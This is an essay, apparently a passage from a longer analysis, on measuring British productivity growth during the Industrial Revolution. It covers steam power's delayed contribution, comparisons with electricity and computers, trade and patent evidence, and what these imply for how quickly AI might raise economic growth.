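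Antràs and Voth also calculated that, given Feinstein's wage figures, returns on capital and land would both have had to grow by 2.65% a year for TFP to grow by 1.5% a year in 1801–1831. They estimate that returns on capital grew by 0.83% a year and returns on land by 0.20%.

The test is independent of the output series in the most important respect, because wage books, charity rents and bond yields contain no information about how much cloth or iron Britain produced. A bad weight for cotton therefore cannot affect them. The two methods do share some data, including income shares from Crafts and the prices and depreciation of capital goods from Feinstein's work on investment. Both also assume competitive markets and constant returns to scale (doubling every input doubles output). Antràs and Voth point out that if these assumptions fail, both methods err by the same amount, so their agreement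 doesn't show that the assumptions hold. Nor does it rule out errors in the price index. If the index missed improvements in goods, real wages and productivity both grew faster than the figures show.

### Longer hours

Early estimates of labour counted workers, which misses any change in how long each of them worked. Voth (2001), in *The Longest Years*, estimated annual working time from court records. Witnesses in criminal trials often mentioned what they were doing at a particular time, and he used six sets of these statements from London and the north of England.

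He estimates that men worked about 30% more hours in 1800 than in the 1750s, and still about 20% more in 1830. The working day stayed at roughly eleven hours. Londoners worked more days, because Monday became an ordinary working day and many religious and political holidays disappeared. He found no sign that people in the north had ever taken Mondays off.

A 30% rise in hours over fifty years is about 0.5% a year. With a weight of one half for labour, it lowers TFP growth by about a quarter of a percentage point, enough to turn the Crafts-Harley figure of 0.1% for 1760–1800 slightly negative. After 1800 the correction raises TFP growth, because hours fell a little.

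Crafts notes that Voth's hours would imply a fall in output per hour between 1760 and 1800. He uses a different series, and considers none of the estimates of hours in this period very reliable. Women make up at most 24% of the witnesses in any of Voth's samples, so his estimates mainly reflect men's hours. If women did less paid work while men did more, total labour grew by less than those hours suggest. But if Voth is even roughly right, part of the modest rise in consumption came from Britons giving up free time to work more.

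### Six centuries of English productivity

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate productivity in England from 1250 to 1870 without using output at all. They rely on wages and population, which they consider among the best-measured economic series over so long a period. When more people work a fixed amount of land, each additional worker adds less, so wages fall unless productivity rises. In the simplest version of their model:

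Growth of real wages = productivity growth − (land's weight in production × growth of population)

Plague roughly halved England's population between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose substantially. Wages fell again as the population recovered. By 1630 population and wages were both almost exactly at their 1300 levels, so productivity could not have grown in between. The rise in wages after the Black Death of 1348 also shows how strongly wages responded to population, which gives an estimate of land's weight in production. During the seventeenth century wages began to rise above the level predicted by the earlier relationship between wages and population.

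Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that productivity growth was zero before 1600, about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800 (95% range 1–4%), and about 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860 (95% range 3–8%). The central estimates are about 0.2% and 0.5% a year, close to what Antràs and Voth found. They also support Wrigley's point that the growth that needs explaining began well before the spinning jenny.

The later figure of 5% a decade depends heavily on letting land's weight in the model fall. If the weight stays constant, the estimate for the nineteenth century is 16% a decade. England's population grew by about 10% a decade between 1740 and 1860. With land's pre-industrial weight of 0.54, and ignoring capital, productivity had to grow by about 5% a decade to keep wages from falling. With the weight of 0.29 that Bouscasse and colleagues estimate for 1860, it had to grow by about 3%.

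They infer from rents that land's weight in production fell. Labour and capital grew very rapidly after 1760, which should have made land very valuable if production had still depended on it as much, but rents rose only modestly. They argue that this happened because coal-fired steam engines freed the energy supply from its dependence on land. This is somewhat at odds with Crafts's finding that steam contributed little before 1830, although coal was also replacing charcoal in ironmaking by then.

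Technology caused the change in either case. Bouscasse and colleagues say that whether to call it productivity growth or structural change depends on how detailed the model is. Sturgill and Giedeman (2016), in *Factor Shares, Economic Growth, and the Industrial Revolution*, argue more generally that technical progress can alter each input's share of income and need not appear in TFP. A low TFP figure is therefore compatible with a large technological change, provided the change reduced Britain's need for something scarce.

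The estimates have also changed between drafts. The draft of *When Did Growth Begin?* that Marginal Revolution quoted in 2021 had growth of 4% a decade between 1600 and 1810. Another draft had 3% up to 1760 and 6% afterwards. The effect of longer hours on the estimates also depends on the method. In growth accounting, longer hours explain part of output and so lower the TFP estimate. In the wage model, longer hours should have pushed wages down, so more productivity growth is needed to explain why wages held up, and the published estimates rise to 3% and 6% a decade.

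### Population growth as an offset

Population growth put pressure on land and wages throughout these years. Crafts (2002), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, thinks the British economy's achievement was to raise output per worker despite population growth that would have lowered it in earlier centuries.

A rough calculation gives the size of the offset. Britain's population about doubled between 1760 and 1830. If land had stayed fixed, capital had kept pace with the workforce and methods had not improved, output per person would have changed by a factor of 2 to the power of minus land's weight. That is a fall of about 10% with the weight of 0.15 that Antràs and Voth use, and about 31% with the pre-industrial weight of 0.54 from Bouscasse and colleagues. But measured output per person rose by about 25%. So output per person in 1830 was roughly 40–80% higher than it would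 have been with the same population and no improvement in methods, equivalent to growth of 0.5–0.9% a year instead of the measured 0.3%.

Better farming and trade contributed to that difference along with machinery. Crafts estimates technology's contribution for the longer period 1780–1860, which includes the early railways. Labour productivity grew by 0.78% a year, of which TFP growth made up 0.56 points. He adds the contribution of capital growth in the modernised industries (cotton, wool, iron, canals, shipping and railways), on the grounds that new machines brought the new technology into use. This raises technology's contribution to 0.68 points, or 87% of the total. The modernised industries alone contributed 0.46 points, about as much as labour productivity growth had risen since 1700–1780.

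Industrialisation may have caused some of the population growth, which weakens the case for treating population as an offset. After allowing for the extra days people worked, Bouscasse and colleagues find that rising incomes can account for most of England's population growth between 1740 and 1860. However, the response to income was weak, with a doubling of income raising population growth by only 3–6 percentage points a decade. To the extent that industrialisation did produce the extra people, Britain would have had fewer people to feed without it.

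### The cost of the French wars

Britain was at war with France for most of the period from 1793 to 1815, and by Waterloo its public debt had reached 2.3 times GDP. Jeffrey Williamson argued that this borrowing displaced private investment, leaving the country with fewer machines and buildings than it would otherwise have had.

Antràs and Voth doubt this, because private borrowers should then have faced much higher interest rates than the government. Between the 1770s and the 1790s, the yield on Consols rose from 3.74% to 4.54%, while the rate on mortgages from the Sun Fire insurance office rose only from 4.10% to 4.65%, so the gap narrowed. But these mortgage figures stop in 1799, with most of the war still to come. English law also capped interest rates, so lenders short of funds may have refused loans instead of charging more, and recorded rates would not show this.

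Antràs and Voth prefer another explanation, that political instability made firms less certain of the future and more likely to put off investment. Share and government bond prices did become more volatile from the mid-eighteenth century. However, share prices were most volatile in the 1820s, after the wars had ended, so war cannot explain all of the volatility.

Payments on the wartime debts that ITIF cites mostly moved income from British taxpayers to British bondholders, which does not by itself reduce GDP. The wars very probably slowed Britain's growth somewhat, but the evidence for each mechanism is thin, and none of it gives a figure that can be compared with the effect of population.

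### The Engels' pause

The Engels' pause, named after Friedrich Engels's account of industrial poverty, is a period in which British output grew but real wages hardly did. In Feinstein's series, real wages grew by 0.40% a year in 1770–1801, 0.34% in 1801–1831 and 0.56% in 1831–1860. Output per person grew just as slowly as wages in the first two periods, so there was little growth for workers to miss out on before 1830. Wages fell behind after that, when output per hour in Crafts's accounts grew by 1.11% a year in 1830–1856, about twice as fast as Feinstein's wages.

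A common explanation for the stagnation in wages is that most of the gains went to the owners of capital, a view the economic historian Robert Allen has done much to develop. Bouscasse and colleagues instead attribute the stagnation to rapid population growth, and date it to the late eighteenth century and the first years of the nineteenth. ITIF disputes that workers waited fifty years for higher wages, and cites a study in *Oxford Economic Papers* that found little change in labour's share of income between 1820 and 1870.

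The dispute affects what the pause implies about AI. If owners of capital took the gains because machines replaced workers, AI could have a similar effect, but if population growth held wages down, the pause gives no reason to expect AI to hold them down.

### Whether AI faces a comparable offset

Population growth lowers income per person when an economy depends on a resource that cannot grow with the population. In Britain that resource was land, but its weight in the economy had fallen by almost half by 1860, and farming is a far smaller part of rich economies now. So a large part of the explanation for Britain's slow growth does not apply to the countries where AI is spreading fastest. If AI's effect on output per person is small today, population pressure is not offsetting a larger one.

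Other offsets can still be large. In Crafts's figures, UK labour productivity growth fell from 2.08% a year in 1995–2007 to 0.07% in 2007–2016, a drop of two percentage points that began long before generative AI. Cowen guesses that AI will add a quarter to half a percentage point a year to growth. A slowdown a quarter as large as the one after 2007 would cancel even the top of that range.

Uncertainty also applies to AI more readily than land or war debt does, since a firm that expects much better AI next year has a reason to put off reorganising around today's. If investment in AI absorbed savings that other businesses would have borrowed, it could slow the rest of the economy, as Williamson thought war borrowing had. Economists can test for that as Antràs and Voth did, by checking whether other borrowers' interest rates rise relative to the government's.

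## How much steam power added to growth, and when

Steam is the standard example of a technology whose economic effects came late. Anyone who expects AI's effects to be slow because steam's were needs to know how late steam's effects came, and why. National totals don't show this because they combine steam with everything else that changed in Britain. Crafts isolated steam's contribution with a method that economists had devised for computers.

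### Measuring one technology's contribution

A new technology can raise output per worker in two ways. Workers get more of the new equipment, and the industry that supplies the equipment or its services finds cheaper ways to do so. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel had measured both effects for computers in the United States, and Crafts applied their formula to steam in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*:

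Steam's contribution = (steam capital's share of national income × growth of steam capital per worker) + (steam sector's output as a share of GDP × TFP growth in that sector)

As with cotton, even rapid progress adds little while the shares are small. For 1830–1860, Crafts's figures give, in percentage points a year:

- Stationary engines, which drove machinery and pumps: (0.007 × 4.9) + (0.003 × 3.4) = about 0.04
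- Railways: (0.009 × 16.2) + (0.014 × 3.5) = about 0.20

The total of 0.24 points is about a fifth of the growth in output per hour that Crafts later estimated for 1830–1856. Railways accounted for most of the 0.24 points. Before 1830, when the first major line opened between Liverpool and Manchester, steam added less than 0.01 points a year.

Crafts extended the calculation to 1910 and added steamships in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, the 2004 article:

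| Percentage points a year | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

The figure for 1800–1830 rose from 0.008 to 0.02, mainly because Crafts recalculated the value of the engines and doubled their share of national income from 0.2% to 0.4%. The figure for 1760–1800 rose from 0.004 to 0.01 because the 2002 total left out the second term of the formula. Neither change affects the conclusion about the early decades. The estimates for later periods differ more because the 2002 paper stopped at 1860 and missed most of the years when steam contributed most. Steamships made little difference to the peak. In a 2003 draft that excluded them, Crafts estimated 0.38 points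 for 1850–1870, but only 0.21 for 1870–1910.

The 2004 rates, when compounded, imply that steam had raised output per worker by about 1% by 1830 and by nearly 30% by 1910. Data ending in 1830 would therefore leave out almost all of the gain.

### Horsepower

The best record of how much steam power Britain had comes from John Kanefsky, whose figures Crafts reproduces:

| Year | Steam (thousand horsepower) | Water | Wind | Steam's share of the total |
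|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5 | 70 | 10 | 6% |
| 1800 | 35 | 120 | 15 | 21% |
| 1830 | 165 | 165 | 20 | 47% |
| 1870 | 2,060 | 230 | 10 | 90% |
| 1907 | 9,659 | 178 | 5 | 98% |

The 2002 paper puts steam power at 160,000 horsepower in 1830. For 1870, Crafts's calculations use about 1.7 million, the amount actually in use. The 1830 figure is the least certain, because no good source covers the years between 1800, when Watt's patent expired, and 1838, when factory inspectors made their first returns, but historians broadly accept the picture. Steam did not match water power until around 1830, when steam engines made up about 1.5% of the country's capital stock.

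With the lower figure for 1870, steam horsepower grew by about 5–6% a year in each of these periods, with no sudden acceleration after 1830. The same percentage growth contributed more to economic growth later because steam had become a larger part of the economy. Stationary engines' share of national income rose from 0.1% in 1760–1800 to 2.2% in 1870–1910. If horsepower per worker had grown twice as fast in 1800–1830, with the engines' share of income unchanged, annual growth would have been less than 0.02 percentage points higher.

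### Why most users did not want an engine before 1840

Steam power started from a tiny base and spread slowly because it cost most users more than the alternatives. Even in textiles, according to Crafts, water power was cheaper for most of the industry until the 1830s. A mill owner with a good stream had little reason to buy an engine and pay for coal.

The engines also improved very little for forty years. In a Lancashire textile mill, one horsepower of steam cost £20.40 a year in 1800, including coal, labour and the cost of the engine, and the same in 1830. Prices in general fell over those years, so steam became more expensive relative to other things. Crafts tried TFP growth rates for steam power in this period from −0.6% to 1.2% a year and found that the choice made no difference to his main conclusions. The top rate is his estimate for 1830–1850, when it added only 0.02 percentage points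 a year to national growth. The same rate would have added even less before 1830, because the steam sector was smaller.

The big saving came from raising the pressure of the steam, which reduced the coal an engine needed. Crafts gives the amounts burned to produce one horsepower for an hour:

- Newcomen's engine, the type in use before Watt: about 30 lb
- Watt's engine: 12.5 lb
- high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century: 5 lb
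- engines of the early twentieth century: 2 lb

A ten-horsepower Watt engine burned about 1,500 lb of coal in twelve hours, and a high-pressure engine burned 600 lb to do the same work. The yearly cost of a horsepower had fallen to £8 by 1870 and to £4 by 1910.

Engineers in Cornwall were already using high-pressure steam in the early nineteenth century. The county's mines had to bring in expensive coal, and by the early 1830s the improved engines were saving them about £84,300 a year. Lancashire mill owners did not copy them, because coal in Lancashire was cheap, the new engines cost more to install, and a spinning mill needs very steady power. High-pressure steam became worthwhile for the mills only after the invention of the Lancashire boiler in the early 1840s. Saving coal mattered even more on ships, because every ton of coal on board took the place of cargo. In 1870 steamships could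 not profitably sail much further than 3,500 miles, but by the 1890s they could reach the Far East from Britain.

Much of the economy had no use for steam at any price. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power, and agriculture and most services used practically none.

Kishtainy attributes steam's delay to the need for reorganisation and the small size of the industries that used it. The record before 1830 strongly supports the second reason, but offers less evidence for the first. Water-powered mills had already gathered workers into factories, and a mill owner who waited until 1845 to buy an engine was probably waiting for one worth buying. The early delay is therefore a poor guide to a technology that is already cheap to use, and more relevant to one that is still too expensive or unreliable for most of its intended uses.

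Railways took far less than eighty years to affect growth. Within two decades of the opening of the Liverpool and Manchester line, they were adding 0.16 percentage points to annual growth, and by 1855 the capital invested in them equalled 30% of GDP. Steam's most valuable early use was a new form of transport, which few people comparing a steam engine with a waterwheel would have had in mind.

### The cost of doing without steam

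An older way to value a technology is to ask what it would have cost to do the same work without it. Economic historians call the answer the social saving:

Social saving = (cost per unit with the old technology − cost per unit with the new one) × quantity produced with the new one

G. N. von Tunzelmann estimated that Britain's national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower if Watt had not invented his engine. Gary Hawke put the saving from railways in England and Wales in 1850 at £9.7 million, a little under 2% of Britain's GDP of £523 million. These estimates are probably too high. Some of the goods that went by rail would not have been shipped at canal prices, but the formula counts them as if they would have been.

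Crafts links this method to growth accounting with a calculation for a later period, 1870–1910. At constant prices, a horsepower cost £7.90 a year in 1870 and £4.00 in 1910. Multiplying the difference by 9.659 million horsepower gives £37.7 million, or 1.84% of GDP. Spread over forty years, that is 0.05 percentage points a year, the same as the TFP contribution of stationary engines in his growth accounts for the period.

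The social saving therefore corresponds to the second term of Crafts's formula and leaves out the first, the growth of steam capital. Robert Fogel, who made the method famous with his work on American railways, left it out because railway investors earned a normal profit and could have earned the same profit on something else. Without that term, steam's contribution in 1830–1860 falls from 0.24 points to 0.06. Crafts thinks many economists would want an answer in between, since so much money could hardly have gone into other projects without lowering their returns.

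Both methods give a small effect for steam, but they are not independent, because Crafts took his TFP figures for early steam engines and for railways from von Tunzelmann and Hawke. The results also differ for early railways. Hawke's saving, spread over the twenty years after 1830, is about 0.09 points a year, while the TFP term for railways in 1830–1850 is only 0.02. The TFP term may measure only how railways improved after they opened, in which case it would miss the initial gain if the first trains were already much cheaper than the canals and coaches they replaced. The difference is too small to change the overall result.

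### What both methods leave out

Neither method counts spillovers, the gains that a technology brings to people who don't supply it or pay for it. If steam allowed factories to move to a city, where they learned from one another or shared skilled workers, the extra output would count towards national TFP but not towards steam's contribution.

Hawke looked for such effects from railways in the mid-nineteenth century and found them unimportant. Canals had already allowed Birmingham and Manchester to grow into industrial cities, so the railways had little effect on where firms located. In textiles, von Tunzelmann pointed out that inventors had designed all the famous machines, including Arkwright's water frame, for other sources of power.

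In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts (2001) calculated how large the omission could be. TFP in cotton grew by about 2% a year between 1830 and 1860, and the industry's output was equivalent to about 10% of GDP. Even if steam had caused all of that TFP growth, including it would have raised steam's contribution to growth by only about 0.2 percentage points a year. He also calculated that all the TFP growth in cotton, wool and iron between 1780 and 1860, if credited to steam, would come to 0.22 points a year.

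For the railway age, this upper limit would nearly double steam's contribution. For the years before 1830, it would be at least ten times the contribution Crafts measured. The conclusion that steam mattered little before 1830 therefore depends both on the accounting and on historical evidence that the spinning machines did not need steam. That evidence is strong for the eighteenth century.

Spillovers were probably larger after 1850. *A General Purpose Technology at Work* (Rosenberg and Trajtenberg, 2001) used the locations of Corliss engines and waterwheels in the United States to study the effects of the Corliss engine, a more efficient steam engine that delivered smoother power. The paper found that the engine helped move industry from the countryside to large cities, which then attracted more people. Britain got its first Corliss engine in 1861, so similar gains there would make steam's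 effect on growth larger but also later.

Steam eventually acquired the properties of a general-purpose technology, but in 1800 steam engines had few uses outside mines and some factories. Calling steam a general-purpose technology therefore does not establish when it became one. *Technological Revolutions and Economic Growth*, which reviews steam's history in light of theories about such technologies, argues that researchers should define the concept more strictly before applying it to data.

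### Electricity and computers

Paul David's 1991 comparison of computers with the electric dynamo is the main source for the idea that the need to reorganise delays a technology's benefits. In a factory with a central steam engine, rotating shafts and belts carried power to the machines, so managers had to arrange the machines around the shafts. Many factories at first used electricity to turn the same shafts. The larger gain came when each machine had its own motor, because managers could then redesign the building around the flow of work. This became common in the 1920s, about forty years after Thomas Edison began supplying electricity in New York in 1882.

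According to Crafts, TFP growth in American manufacturing rose from 0.5% a year in 1899–1919 to 5.3% in 1919–1929. David and Gavin Wright found that TFP accelerated more in industries that had gone further in giving machines their own motors. Their results imply that the switch to individual motors added 2.4 percentage points a year to manufacturing TFP growth in the 1920s. Manufacturing was about 30% of the economy, so this added roughly 0.7 points a year to TFP growth in the whole economy.

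In his 2002 paper, Crafts estimated that electricity added 0.54 points a year to American productivity growth over 1899–1929, of which spillovers from factory redesign supplied 0.24. Computers, software and communications equipment added 0.61 points in 1974–1990, even without any allowance for spillovers. Both exceed the best that steam managed in any period. Crafts, in *How Does Technological Progress Impact Work?*, later put revised figures for the three technologies side by side:

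| Technology | Period | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1830 | 0.014 |
| | 1830–1870 | 0.30 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.31 |
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1919 | 0.40 |
| | 1919–1929 | 0.28 |
| | 1919–1929, with spillovers | 0.64 |
| Computers and communications, United States | 1974–1995 | 0.77 |
| | 1995–2004 | 1.50 |
| | 2004–2012 | 0.64 |

The revised estimate of the spillover from electricity in the 1920s is 0.36 points, about half of what David and Wright's result implies, so economists are still far from certain how much factory redesign contributed.

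In 1899–1919, before most of the redesign, electricity was already adding 0.40 points a year, about as much as steam did at its peak. The forty-year lag that writers on AI often cite is the time electricity took to reach its largest effect, and it had a noticeable effect much earlier. Steam was slower, taking about sixty years from Watt's patent to have a noticeable effect and eighty to a hundred to reach its largest.

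The price of computers for a given performance fell rapidly year after year, an advantage steam never had. Computers' contribution to growth in 1974–1990 came partly from their larger share of national income (3.3%, compared with at most 0.4% for steam engines before 1830) and partly from faster growth in computing capital. The capital term of 0.44 points implies that this capital grew by about 13% a year relative to labour (0.44 ÷ 0.033), compared with roughly 4% for steam horsepower per worker.

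Some of the gap arises because statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in performance, and nobody has done the same for steam engines. Crafts estimates that this adjustment raises the contribution of computers by a little under 0.2 points. Without it, his 2004 figure of 0.68 for 1974–1990 would be about 0.5, still more than steam's peak of 0.41. He concluded that the "true paradox" about computers was that people had expected so much of them so soon.

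Crafts infers that the wait for a noticeable economic benefit has shortened with each new technology. This is plausible, but it rests on three cases from two countries, and the length of each wait depends on the starting date. The wait for steam is even longer if counted from Newcomen's engines, which were pumping water out of mines long before 1769, but short if counted from the first practical high-pressure mill engines in the 1840s.

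### A new method of invention

Steam directly accounted for only a small part of Britain's later productivity growth, and the rest came from other sources across a wider range of industries. In the growth accounts that Crafts used alongside his steam estimates, TFP grew by 0.75% a year between 1831 and 1873. Steam contributed only about 0.12 percentage points a year between 1830 and 1870. Crafts calls it "surely misconceived" to explain nineteenth-century growth mainly by steam.

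In his 2021 paper, Crafts argues that this something was a better way of inventing, which raised the rate of technical progress in the long run. Kishtainy describes it as finding ways to turn scientific knowledge into useful products. For example, work on high-pressure steam engines intensified after 1850, once the theory of heat had explained why high pressure saved coal. Cornish engineers had found the saving by experiment decades earlier, but everyone else learned from the theory why it was worth pursuing.

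The argument fits the timing of British growth, since better research should raise productivity only after it produces inventions and firms adopt them. For the same reason, slow growth in the early decades is not evidence for or against the argument.

Crafts thinks AI could have a similar effect because it may make research itself more productive. The University of Sussex's *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* (2021), an announcement of the paper, quotes him as expecting AI to affect national productivity faster than steam or electricity did, but still with a delay while the technology improves and businesses reorganise. He expects a shorter delay because rich countries now have more scientific knowledge, spend more on research and have better capital markets, and because machine-learning systems improve themselves. He made this forecast before ChatGPT existed.

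The effect of a new method of invention on growth also depends on whether ideas are getting harder to find. Crafts cites Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that the United States has to double its number of researchers every thirteen years to keep TFP growth constant. If that is right, an AI system that doubled every researcher's productivity once would offset thirteen years of increasing difficulty, and growth would then slow again without further gains. Crafts is less pessimistic, pointing out that TFP is an imperfect measure of technical progress and that the number of new American books on technology tripled between 1965 and 1995, while research spending rose about two and a half times. But a count of titles gives a minor manual the same weight as a major advance, so it is weak evidence that research is as productive as it was.

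## Whether the estimates miss growth that trade, patents and new goods reveal

In 1806 Patrick Colquhoun, a magistrate who estimated Britain's national wealth, wrote that the progress of its manufactures over the previous thirty years inspired "wonder and astonishment". The revised estimates put the growth of output per person at only 0.35–0.56% a year between 1780 and 1801. Perhaps only a few spectacular industries impressed him, although he mentioned silk, linen and hosiery as well as cotton and steam. Or perhaps the estimates leave out some of the growth he saw.

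Berg and Hudson side with Colquhoun in *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution* (1990, published in the *Economic History Review* in 1992). They argue that the figures are unreliable and probably too low, and that even accurate national accounts could not show whether an industrial revolution took place. Crafts and Harley dispute the claim about the figures much more than the one about national accounts.

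### Industries, services and people missing from the records

Crafts's industrial figures cover only a sample of industries. Berg and Hudson list food processing, metal wares, distilling, lead, furniture, coachmaking, chemicals and engineering among the omissions. The sample also favours finished goods over materials, so it may miss changes such as the metalworkers' switch from precious metals to cheap alloys. Crafts and Harley assumed that the missing trades grew like the slower measured ones. Berg and Hudson reject this assumption because they see no clear line between modern and traditional industry. Cotton manufacturers, for example, ran steam-powered spinning mills while also employing handloom weavers. Peter Stubs kept an inn in Warrington, brewed beer and made files, which he strengthened with carbon from the dregs of his beer barrels.

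Stubs's trade improved without a factory, but his example doesn't show how fast such trades grew. Reworking the data has changed the total less than one might expect. R. V. Jackson gave fast-growing industries larger weights and found that industrial growth accelerated as early as the 1780s. According to Antràs and Voth, his index is otherwise close to the Crafts-Harley one. Crafts and Harley accepted his index as a possible reading of the evidence but insisted that any revision should be downwards. Javier Cuenca Esteban used customs records of cotton prices to argue that textiles grew much faster, but most other scholars were not convinced.

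The estimates may also miss growth in small firms. Starting a business in most trades probably took little money, so Berg and Hudson think industry may have expanded mainly through small firms that left few records. How much this matters depends on how historians measured each trade. Customs officers recorded raw cotton at the ports regardless of the size of the firm that would spin it, and excise officers taxed small soap-makers as well as large ones. The objection is stronger for untaxed trades such as furniture and metal wares, which are largely the trades that the sample omits.

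Crafts had little direct evidence on shops, wholesalers, banks or transport, so he assumed that productivity in services grew no faster than in industry. Broadberry and van Leeuwen's more direct estimates give almost the same total growth.

Peter Lindert, who helped to compile the occupational figures behind the industry weights, warned that the numbers for even the largest groups could be wrong by as much as 60%. Berg and Hudson also point out that the figures come mainly from burial records, which seldom give a woman's or a child's work. Yet women and children probably made up a larger part of the manufacturing workforce in these years than at any other time. The wheel on the early spinning jenny, for example, was most comfortable for a child of nine to twelve. If the figures miss a rise in the number of women and children at work, labour grew faster than the estimates assume and TFP grew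 more slowly.

National averages can hide rapid change in one region. Berg and Hudson put the growth of British wool textile output at 150% over the eighteenth century, or 0.9% a year, while Yorkshire's share rose from about 20% to about 60%. If national output rose from 100 to 250, Yorkshire's rose from 20 to 150, or 2% a year, and the rest of the country's rose from 80 to 100, or 0.2% a year. Crafts defended the use of national figures, arguing that Britain had a well-integrated market for many goods by the early nineteenth century. Berg and Hudson answer that workers, credit and business contacts stayed regional for much longer. They may be right, and Yorkshire's growth surely transformed the lives of people there, but the national figure of 0.9% is still correct.

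Crafts and Harley agree that industrial change altered social structure, family behaviour and saving. They consider Britain's unusually rapid move out of farming more remarkable than its growth rate. The remaining dispute is over whether the trades outside cotton, iron and transport also became much more productive.

### Temin's trade test

Direct evidence on productivity in those trades is scarce, so the economic historian Peter Temin looked at Britain's imports and exports. His test, in *Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution* (1997), uses a trade model that goes back to the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo. The model has two countries, Britain and the rest of the world, and labour is the only input.

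Let a be the hours that a British worker needs to make a good, a\* the hours that a foreign worker needs, and w and w\* their wages. Britain makes the good if it can do so more cheaply:

a × w < a\* × w\*, which is the same as a\*/a > w/w\*

Britain therefore exports the goods in which its productivity advantage is larger than its wage disadvantage, and imports the rest. Suppose a foreign worker needs 2 hours to make as much cloth as a British worker makes in one hour, 1.3 hours to make as much soap, and 1.1 hours to make as many hats. If British wages are 5% higher than foreign wages, Britain exports all three.

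Now suppose British productivity triples in cloth and stays the same in everything else. Foreigners buy more British cloth, the mills compete for workers, and British wages rise to, say, 20% above foreign ones. Hatters are only 10% more productive than their foreign rivals, so Britain starts to import hats. If soap-makers and hatters had also become 50% more productive, their advantages would be 95% and 65%, and Britain would keep exporting soap and hats even with wages 40% higher than abroad.

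Temin reasoned that if Crafts and Harley were right, Britain should have imported most manufactures other than cotton and iron. *The Book of T*, an essay that works through his paper, gives his figures for 1850, which come from Ralph Davis's study of British trade. Britain exported £4.7 million of linens, £1.2 million of silks and more than £5 million of hardware, cutlery and other metal goods. It also exported beer, glass, soap, candles, hats, books, weapons and umbrellas. Its imports, led by £23.7 million of raw cotton, were all food and raw materials except for silks, watches and clocks, and a few cotton and woollen articles.

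Temin concluded that the older picture of widespread technical change was more accurate. The revised estimates had cut the contribution of industries outside the modernised group from 0.55 percentage points a year to 0.02, which he thought was far too low.

The test shows which goods Britain could sell, but not how fast anyone's productivity grew. A hatter with a large advantage in 1760 could have kept exporting until 1850 without improving at all. The figures are also for 1850, so they cannot show that progress was widespread by 1830, when the period ends. Temin's model has no land, so it omits the pressure of a growing population on the food supply.

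### How population growth could produce the same exports

Harley and Crafts (2000), in *Simulating the Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution*, replied with a computable general equilibrium model, a set of equations for production, incomes and spending in which prices adjust until every market balances. They started from the British economy of 1841 and asked what it would have looked like with the population and technology of 1770. In the model, the differences between the two economies are due to changes in technology, population and investment.

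In a 1998 draft, they modelled the economy of 1770 by cutting British labour to 44% of its 1841 level and capital to 37%. They assumed that cotton cloth had cost about six times as much to produce as in 1841, other textiles twice as much and metal goods about 70% more. They also assumed that farms had needed at least 50% more of every input, and that hatters, soap-makers and glassmakers had been exactly as productive in 1770 as in 1841.

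Exports of those other manufactures still grew, because Britain's population more than doubled while its farmland hardly expanded. Food became harder to produce at home, so the country imported more of it and had to export goods to pay for it. Cotton paid for much of this food, but cotton prices fell so quickly that earnings from cotton exports rose far more slowly than the quantity sold. Other manufactures helped to pay for the rest.

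Harley and Crafts tested this explanation by removing land as an input to farming in their model, so that extra workers and capital could raise food output without diminishing returns. The table shows how many times larger each quantity was in 1841 than in 1770.

| | Actual | Model | Model without diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton exports | 253 | 239 | 45 |
| Metal exports | 4.5 | 31 | 5.5 |
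| Exports of other traded manufactures | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Output of other traded manufactures | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |

Exports of other manufactures more than doubled in the main version of the model, as they did in reality, but barely grew in the version without diminishing returns. Scarce land therefore accounts for most of the modelled increase. But the model greatly overstates the growth of metal exports, and it explains only part of the growth in the output of other manufactures, so Temin's view may be partly right.

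The result also depends on how the model treats foreign competition. In Temin's version, British and foreign hats are identical, so Britain loses the whole market if its costs rise slightly. Harley and Crafts assume that buyers see British and foreign hats as somewhat different goods. If British hats become 1% more expensive relative to foreign ones, their sales relative to foreign hats fall by 2%. This rules out the outcome Temin was looking for, in which Britain stops exporting hats altogether. Their assumption is more realistic, since a Sheffield knife was not the same as a German one, but it makes it much easier to explain why Britain kept exporting many goods.

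Harley and Crafts also tried letting productivity grow in the other traded manufactures. When it grew 0.2% a year, exports rose 2.3-fold, close to the actual figure, but when it grew 0.5% a year, they rose 3.4-fold, which is too much. The trade figures are thus compatible with slow progress in many industries. In their productivity accounts for 1780–1860, progress of 0.2% a year in these industries, with no offsetting decline elsewhere, raises national productivity growth from 0.55% to 0.59% a year. Temin could therefore be right that technical change was widespread, but this would add little to the national total.

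### Patents

Patents give more direct evidence of invention. Sullivan (1989), in *England's Age of invention*, estimates that English patenting accelerated in 1757. Before then, the number of patents grew by about 0.5% a year, doubling in about 130 years. Afterward it grew by about 3.6% a year, doubling every nineteen or twenty years. Economics Observatory, a British website where economists explain research, gives an average of seven patents a year until the 1750s and about 500 by the 1840s. Those averages imply growth of nearly 5% a year, so the acceleration does not depend on exactly how one fits the trend.

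Sullivan (1990), in *The Revolution of Ideas*, then looked at which industries the patents came from. Patenting accelerated soon after 1760 in the industries known for new technology, but many patents also came from industries without that reputation. He concluded that there was probably no single leading sector. His findings are evidence that inventiveness was not confined to cotton and iron.

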